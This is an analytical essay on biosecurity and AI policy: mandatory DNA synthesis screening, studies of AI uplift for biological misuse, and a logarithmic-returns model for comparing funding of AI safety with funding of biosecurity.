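A new benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. NIST will write the standards and test both the systems and the suppliers, whereas under the 2024 framework suppliers largely vouched for themselves. A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

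The government will phase these requirements in over 340 days, so they reach full force in October 2027. Until then, suppliers have no general federal duty to screen orders, and those with no federally funded customers will have none afterwards either. Older laws on dangerous agents and exports still apply. The policy is meant to encourage screening of all orders but provides no means of enforcing this. A later president can also revise it, as Trump replaced Biden's.

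Only Congress can close the gap for private buyers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* summarises a bill that Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced in January 2026 and that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, supports. It would direct the Commerce Secretary to make gene synthesis suppliers screen orders and customers, and would create a place at NIST to test new biosecurity tools. The House has its own bipartisan bill. Neither had become law by 12 November, when NTI was already asking the sponsors to combine the two and pass the result early in the next Congress. Major American suppliers support a law that covers the whole market.

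Foreign suppliers are harder to reach. ChinaTalk reports that about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China and argues for adding screening to the American talks with Beijing on AI. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market may do more than diplomacy to spread screening, since foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet American standards. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing similar measures.

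### How much credit AI policy deserves

Screening might have become compulsory even without AI policy. The voluntary guidance was 13 years old when Biden signed his order, and the companies wanted firmer rules. Hopkins attributes the momentum behind screening to national security concerns in both parties, industry support and a series of biosecurity incidents. The May 2025 order grew out of a dispute about laboratory safety that had intensified during COVID-19, and an administration hostile to Biden's AI policy could support it without seeming inconsistent. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* also gives conservatives a commercial reason to support screening, arguing that companies that screen would gain an advantage and those that refused would lose access to the largest market.

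Still, the measure had remained voluntary through several administrations and the worst pandemic in a century, and it became a condition of funding only after Biden's AI order. The order gave officials a deadline and a model for enforcing the rule through federal funding. Both later policies kept that model. AI policy probably brought a funding rule forward by some years, though nobody can show how many. The AI incidents of 2026 may also have helped end a delay of more than a year.

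AI policy helped only a narrow part of biosecurity, though. Screening appealed to AI policymakers because it guards against a danger that AI might increase and because, as ChinaTalk observes, most of the burden falls on DNA suppliers and very little on AI developers. An AI executive could therefore sign the June letter while placing almost no burden on his own company. Hospital planning, stockpiles and vaccines had no comparable place in the AI order. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who called screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wanted more money for vaccine development and hospital preparedness, which would help against a natural pandemic as well as a deliberate one.

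The attention has not brought enough money or people even for screening. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, said in the same article that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the funding. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of the biosecurity non-profit Sentinel Bio called the November policy a "big step" towards their goal of having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen by 2030. But as far as they could tell, no one was working full-time on securing benchtop machines. Although AI policy and biosecurity were allies when officials drafted the rule, they may still compete for the people needed to implement it.

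AI is also making the task harder. Monrad and colleagues wrote that technical advances over the previous six months, some of them in AI, had forced them to change their plans. They added that they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being a reliable safeguard. A longtermist who credits AI policy with the rule should also count the damage AI progress may do to it.

The exchange between the two fields has also gone the other way, with a biosecurity policy that includes an AI provision. In July 2026 the administration published a policy that bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and requires institutions to review all their life-science work for certain risks, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports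 that the policy also covers AI.

### The cost of early warnings

Biological weapons helped AI safety advocates explain their concerns, because governments already worried about such weapons. In an October 2023 interview with Tantum Collins, which Wiblin and Harris published, Rob Wiblin said that the use of AI for bioterrorism "could be serious in the next few years". He called it an imminent threat, though he said nobody knew how serious it would be or how many people would try it.

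Leicht thinks warnings like this made some officials see the danger as much more urgent than the evidence justified. When studies then suggested that existing models added little risk, advocates who had relied on the biological example lost credibility.

The best-known early study was RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published in January 2024. Christopher Mouton and colleagues asked small teams to play attackers and write plans, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. RAND's interim report, published three months earlier, had said that the models could offer guidance that might assist in planning an attack, so an official who read only that report would have been more worried than the final results warranted.

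OpenAI found something similar that month. It gave a set of questions to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. The people with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers on average, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Both studies tested planning or knowledge, not laboratory work. The models they tested are now about three years old, so the findings are evidence about whether the warnings of 2023 were premature, but very little evidence about the danger today.

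Berger pointed out in March 2024 that Open Philanthropy had supported researchers on both sides. One group of its grantees had reported that language models could help people with little training to develop new pathogens, and another had produced the RAND result. This answers any suspicion that longtermist money paid only for alarming research, but it doesn't remove Leicht's problem, since the alarming paper could reach officials first and make a stronger impression.

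A much better test appeared in February 2026. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Over several weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted laboratory tasks chosen to represent skills relevant to biological misuse. In the group with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the group that had only the internet.

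Those percentages correspond to about four and five people, so the trial can't show that AI made novices worse, or that it made no difference. If AI had doubled the success rate, the result would have been about ten completions against five, which could still have been chance in a trial of this size. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62. The trial is strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot of mid-2025 could turn an ordinary person into a competent virologist in a few weeks. A moderate effect is still possible, and the trial can't show what the more capable models of late 2026 would do. It also didn't test people who already had some training, whom AI might help more.

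### Why developers strengthened their safeguards anyway

AI companies had begun to treat the danger more seriously before the trial started. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against biological and similar misuse, and with stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these measures, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In July OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability under its own safety policy, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm.

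OpenAI applied its stronger biological safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

These decisions are compatible with the trial. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI had a measurable effect on what novices could do, while the companies had to decide whether they could safely assume it had none. A model can fail to produce a clear effect in a small trial and still be risky enough to justify precautions, especially when one success could be catastrophic. The June 2026 announcement also concerned attackers with resources, and a trial of novices provides little information about them. The companies have mixed incentives, since warning about a model's abilities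 also advertises those abilities. But the safeguards can block legitimate biologists and annoy paying customers, so the decisions are better evidence of concern than a public statement would be.

If Leicht is right, the early warnings did their harm in 2025, when an official who had heard in 2023 that the danger was close, and then that RAND had found nothing, might have ignored the companies' notices. But he does not name an official who reacted this way or a measure that failed because of it, and the AI Action Plan endorsed DNA screening two months after Anthropic's decision. The loss of credibility therefore fell mainly on people seeking limits on AI models. Biosecurity advocates' case for screening predated ChatGPT, and they could still make it even to someone who thought the AI warnings were exaggerated.

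The June 2026 letter relied on that older case. The letter, reproduced in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), notes that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialities. But the signatories called the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

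## How much a policy opening should change priorities

Berger treated the laws and institutes of 2023 as a reason to fund more AI work, while Barnett thought they made extra advocates less necessary. Both effects can be real, so much of the dispute is about which is larger. Nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, but a simple model can give a condition that a policy window must meet before it should attract more money.

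### The value of an extra dollar

A problem's tractability could change as its field grows, but Berger's organisation assumes by default that it stays the same. Under this assumption, returns are logarithmic, so raising a field's budget from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as raising it from $100 million to $200 million.

The formula for an extra dollar follows in two steps. First, write down the total good done, where "ln" is the natural logarithm:

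good done = importance × tractability × ln(resources) + a constant

Then work out how fast that total rises as resources increase. The slope of ln(resources) is 1 ÷ resources, so:

value of an extra dollar = importance × tractability ÷ resources already spent

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, explained why returns might be logarithmic in many fields. Suppose a field contains many separate problems that take anywhere from a week to decades to solve, and the harder ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. People solve the easy ones first. If there are about as many problems at each level of difficulty, and each level is ten times harder than the last, then each tenfold increase in total work brings roughly the same additional benefit. His examples include lobbying for a range of related policy changes, so he meant the argument to cover some political work as well as research.

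### When an opening raises a cause's priority

Salience can raise two terms in this formula: tractability and the resources already spent. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* warns that people tend to work on whichever issue grabs their attention first, and that they can probably do more good on problems that not everyone is discussing. The warning is sound about crowding, but it omits the possibility that attention may make the work more productive.

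Suppose a policy window multiplies tractability by k and resources by m, and that a share s of the gains survives. Compared with ordinary work whose gains last, the value of an extra dollar changes by this factor:

value during the window ÷ value before it = k × s ÷ m

The cause becomes more attractive only if k × s is greater than m.

In an example with invented figures, officials' new interest makes work four times as productive (k = 4), but only 30 percent of the gains outlast the next change of government (s = 0.3), and other funders raise total spending by half (m = 1.5). An extra dollar then does 20 percent less good than before the window opened (4 × 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8), even though governments are far more receptive. At least 37.5 percent of the gains would have to last for an extra dollar to do as much good as before.

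A slower campaign for a statute during the same window might pass the test. If it were only twice as productive as usual but 80 percent of its gains lasted, the result would be about 1.07. The survival share also depends on when the danger arrives. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months, which would have been long enough if dangerous models had appeared in 2024. Someone who expects powerful AI very soon should therefore worry less about whether a rule will last.

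The tractability multiplier, k, must be based on risk removed rather than laws passed. Barnett's argument implies that k could even be less than 1. In the earlier illustration of his view, public alarm cut a campaign's effect from 20 percentage points to 5, which would make k one quarter.

More money may also arrive after political interest has faded. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments are on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, though new projects can absorb some of the increase. Berger estimated in 2024 that the number of catastrophic-risk projects good enough to fund had been rising by around 50 percent a year, though he saw early signs of a slowdown. At that rate, the number would grow 2.25-fold in two years, so the AI budget has probably grown faster than the number of projects worth funding.

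### Comparing AI with biosecurity

The break-even condition compares a cause only with itself at an earlier time, so a donor choosing between two causes has to apply the formula to each and divide one result by the other.

Ajeya Cotra's risk estimates have midpoints of 25 percent for AI and 2 percent for biology, which makes AI 12.5 times as important. In 2024 Coefficient Giving committed 5.6 times as much to AI as to biosecurity. If the two causes were equally tractable, an extra dollar would have done about 2.2 times as much good in AI as in biosecurity (12.5 ÷ 5.6).

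Toby Ord's 2020 estimates make AI only three times as important as biosecurity, which leads to the opposite answer. Dividing 3 by 5.6 gives 0.54, so an extra dollar would have done about 1.9 times as much good in biosecurity as in AI.

| Risk estimates | AI risk ÷ biological risk | Value of an extra dollar in AI ÷ value in biosecurity, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, widest gap (30% and 1%) | 30 | 5.4 |
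| Cotra, midpoints (25% and 2%) | 12.5 | 2.2 |
| Cotra, narrowest gap (20% and 3%) | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Ord, 2020 (1 in 10 and 1 in 30) | 3 | 0.54 |

A donor gets the most from a fixed budget when the last dollar does equal good in every cause. Coefficient Giving calls this "equalizing marginal philanthropic returns" and uses the idea in its global health portfolio. If returns are logarithmic and the causes are equally tractable, this means dividing the money in proportion to the risks. The split then depends on whose risk estimates the donor trusts. Coefficient Giving committed $198 million to the two causes in 2024, of which biosecurity received $30 million. Under this method, biosecurity would have received about $15 million using Cotra's midpoints or about $50 million using Ord's estimates.

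Cotra doesn't believe the two causes are equally tractable, so her risk estimates are consistent with her advice that some generalists should move to biosecurity. At the midpoints of those estimates, biosecurity is the higher priority if doubling its resources would solve more than 2.2 times as large a share of the problem as doubling AI's would.

Neither comparison shows a clear winner by the method's usual standards. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores problems on a scale where two points represent a tenfold difference, and it treats a gap of three points (about thirtyfold) or less as close. A twofold gap is about 0.6 points.

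### What the comparison leaves out

The funding ratio comes from a single donor, whose AI total excludes governance grants. Adding those grants would weaken the case for AI, but using Cotra's midpoints, they would have had to exceed $200 million in 2024 to remove AI's lead. The ratio also uses one year's commitments in place of total spending to date. Because the two causes received nearly equal funding in 2019, the gap in total spending is probably smaller, which would favour AI.

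Government spending could change the answer more. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, an essay that discusses biodefence start-ups, describes federal agencies as the usual answer to who will pay for such work. It reports that the US budget proposal for 2026 would have cut BARDA's funding by $361 million. The proposed cut was more than twice the $150 million that Coefficient Giving had committed to biosecurity in 2026 by September.

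Most of BARDA's $1.8 billion budget goes to work that longtermists wouldn't have chosen. But if a tenth of it counted toward biosecurity spending, the 2026 total would rise to about $330 million, and Coefficient Giving's expected AI spending would be only three times as large. On Ord's estimates, the two causes would then receive about the same funding relative to their risk. A fair count would also have to include what governments and AI companies spend on making AI safe.

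80,000 Hours usually counts only the people and money aimed directly at a problem. It allows for everyone else's work by giving the problem a lower tractability score, since other groups will already have tried some of the promising ideas. A donor who uses this method doesn't have to decide how much of BARDA's budget is relevant, but can't assume that AI and biosecurity are equally tractable.

The risk estimates don't match perfectly either. Ord's cover a century, while Cotra gave no period and acknowledged that hers slightly undervalue defences against disease.

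### Acting before the estimates are firm

A funder who sees such different answers may want to do more research before moving any money. Whether that is wise depends on what the funder will still be able to do once the research is finished.

Suppose a funder has a 50% chance of being right about AI. An AI grant would do 4 units of good if the funder is right and none if not, while a biosecurity grant would reliably do 1 unit. A year of research would show whether the funder is right. Funding AI now has an expected value of 2. If the opportunity will still be there in a year, waiting has an expected value of 2.5, because the funder can choose the AI grant if it would work and the biosecurity grant if it wouldn't. But if the window will close and cut the value of a successful AI grant to 1.5, the expected value of waiting falls to 1.25. The funder should then act now, despite having only even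 odds of being right. This invented example fits a grant better than a career, because someone who retrains for several years can't easily change course when the research comes in.

Delay can be harmful even when no policy window is closing. Berger regrets how slowly Open Philanthropy acted on lead poisoning. It received a report on the subject in 2021 but took another two and a half years to start work in earnest, making only three related grants in the meantime. Each delay seemed reasonable, first because another funder appeared to have the problem covered and later because staff wanted to finish reviewing budgets. Berger concluded that they should have funded the best opportunities while the investigation continued, even at the risk of having to cut back later.

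Sometimes it is better to hold money back. In 2021 the charity evaluator GiveWell expected to carry over about $110 million, a fifth of the money it planned to raise, because it thought it would find much better grants over the next few years (Berger 2021, *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*). In *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, Berger and Favaloro (2022) described the ideal version of this policy, in which a funder ranks every grant it could make over the next 50 years and pays for the best ones until the money runs out. Their rough model suggested spending 8 to 10 percent of the remaining assets each year. They were writing about global health, but a longtermist could use the same reasoning to save money for a future policy window if it was likely to be better than the current one.

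Such a policy window has to open before the danger arrives. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord considered when people should do different kinds of work on existential risk. Because distant threats are hard to foresee, he thought that specific research done early could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. He thought that training people, gaining influence and building a movement could be worth ten times as much if done early, since the results would be useful whichever threat turned out to matter most. He cited a survey of AI experts whose median estimate was an even chance of human-level AI by 2040.

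Many experts now expect transformative AI much sooner, which weakens the case for saving. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so they can do more with money they receive now than in two years. Funders can also prepare for a policy window without holding cash until it opens. For example, WHO negotiators aim to finish the missing part of the pandemic agreement by May 2027, so a donor who wants to influence it should pay for analysis and drafting now.

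### Objections to the method

Returns may not be logarithmic. In a more general model, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to resources raised to a power η (eta), and logarithmic returns are the case where η = 1. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Open Philanthropy used η = 0.375 for GiveWell's charities, which means returns diminish more slowly. In this model, the break-even condition becomes k × s > m^η.

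This change reverses the result of the earlier example. With η = 0.375, a 50 percent rise in resources lowers the value of the next dollar by a factor of only 1.16. Since k × s was 1.2, the window slightly raises the cause's priority. The ranking based on Ord's estimates also reverses. If the two causes would be equally tractable on equal budgets, AI now leads by a factor of about 1.6, and biosecurity leads only if η is above roughly 0.64.

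Returns to most AI and biosecurity research probably diminish faster than the gentler curve implies. In a hypothetical example from Berger and Favaloro, a bednet charity does 1,100 units of good per dollar with its first extra $10 million and 1,000 with the next $10 million. For a malaria research charity, the figure falls from 2,000 to 500, because there may not be enough qualified scientists to hire. AI safety research is more like the second charity. A programme that buys masks may be more like the first, in which case biosecurity could absorb a large increase in funding without doing much less good per dollar.

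Some work also brings almost no benefit until there is enough of it. In early 2020, an extra million dollars could not have developed a COVID-19 vaccine and delivered it to billions of people, but another $100 billion might have made a large difference. Cotton-Barratt warned that the logarithmic pattern can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or when one success is worth far more than the rest. In one of his examples, people worked on 100 problems at once, each 5 percent harder than the last. Doubling their resources late in the process cut the value of further work by a factor of only 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it.

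This is a serious problem for policy windows, which often depend on a single bill. Cotton-Barratt's partial answer is that when nobody knows how much work a problem will take, the expected benefit often still grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. But if a funder knows which legislators are undecided and what they want, it should estimate the campaign's chances directly rather than use this rule.

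The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours' method gives too much weight to neglectedness. One reason to agree is that people may have ignored a problem because they could do little about it. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when people have bad reasons for it. How promising a problem looks also depends on how broadly a donor defines it. Malaria looks more promising than global health as a whole because it is an unusually good part of that field. A donor could similarly make biosecurity look better by comparing only its best projects with all of AI safety.

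Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it, because a higher risk means a shorter expected future to protect. The size of a risk is therefore an imperfect measure of its importance. If humanity faces a 20 percent chance of extinction every century, it can expect only about four more centuries after surviving this one, compared with 49 at 2 percent. This matters more for choosing between existential risk and global health than for choosing between AI and biosecurity, because work on AI and work on pandemics protect the same future.

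Each risk reduces the value of preventing the other, which slightly favours AI over biosecurity. Someone who sees a 25 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity should value preventing a pandemic a quarter less, since AI might kill everyone anyway. A 2 percent risk from biology hardly reduces the value of AI work. If the risks are independent, Cotra's importance ratio rises from 12.5 to about 16.

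The most practical objection is that people can't move between causes as easily as money can. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median, so a twofold advantage for either cause matters much less than how good someone is at the job. An experienced AI adviser should probably stay in AI policy even if Ord's estimates are right. 80,000 Hours also recommends that a large group divide its people among several problems according to their comparative advantages.

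Some people could move more easily than they expect, however. Cotra's advice to scientists and engineers, for example, covered physicists and mechanical engineers. In *AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more*, Tyler John favoured sending generalists to biosecurity partly because AI had a greater shortage of specialised skills such as machine learning and diplomacy. *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk* describes the group already working on existential biological risks as small enough to fit on a single short-haul flight, compared with more than 200 organisations in AI safety. Money alone can't fix that shortage of people, so an experienced project leader could be worth more to biosecurity than the next few million dollars.
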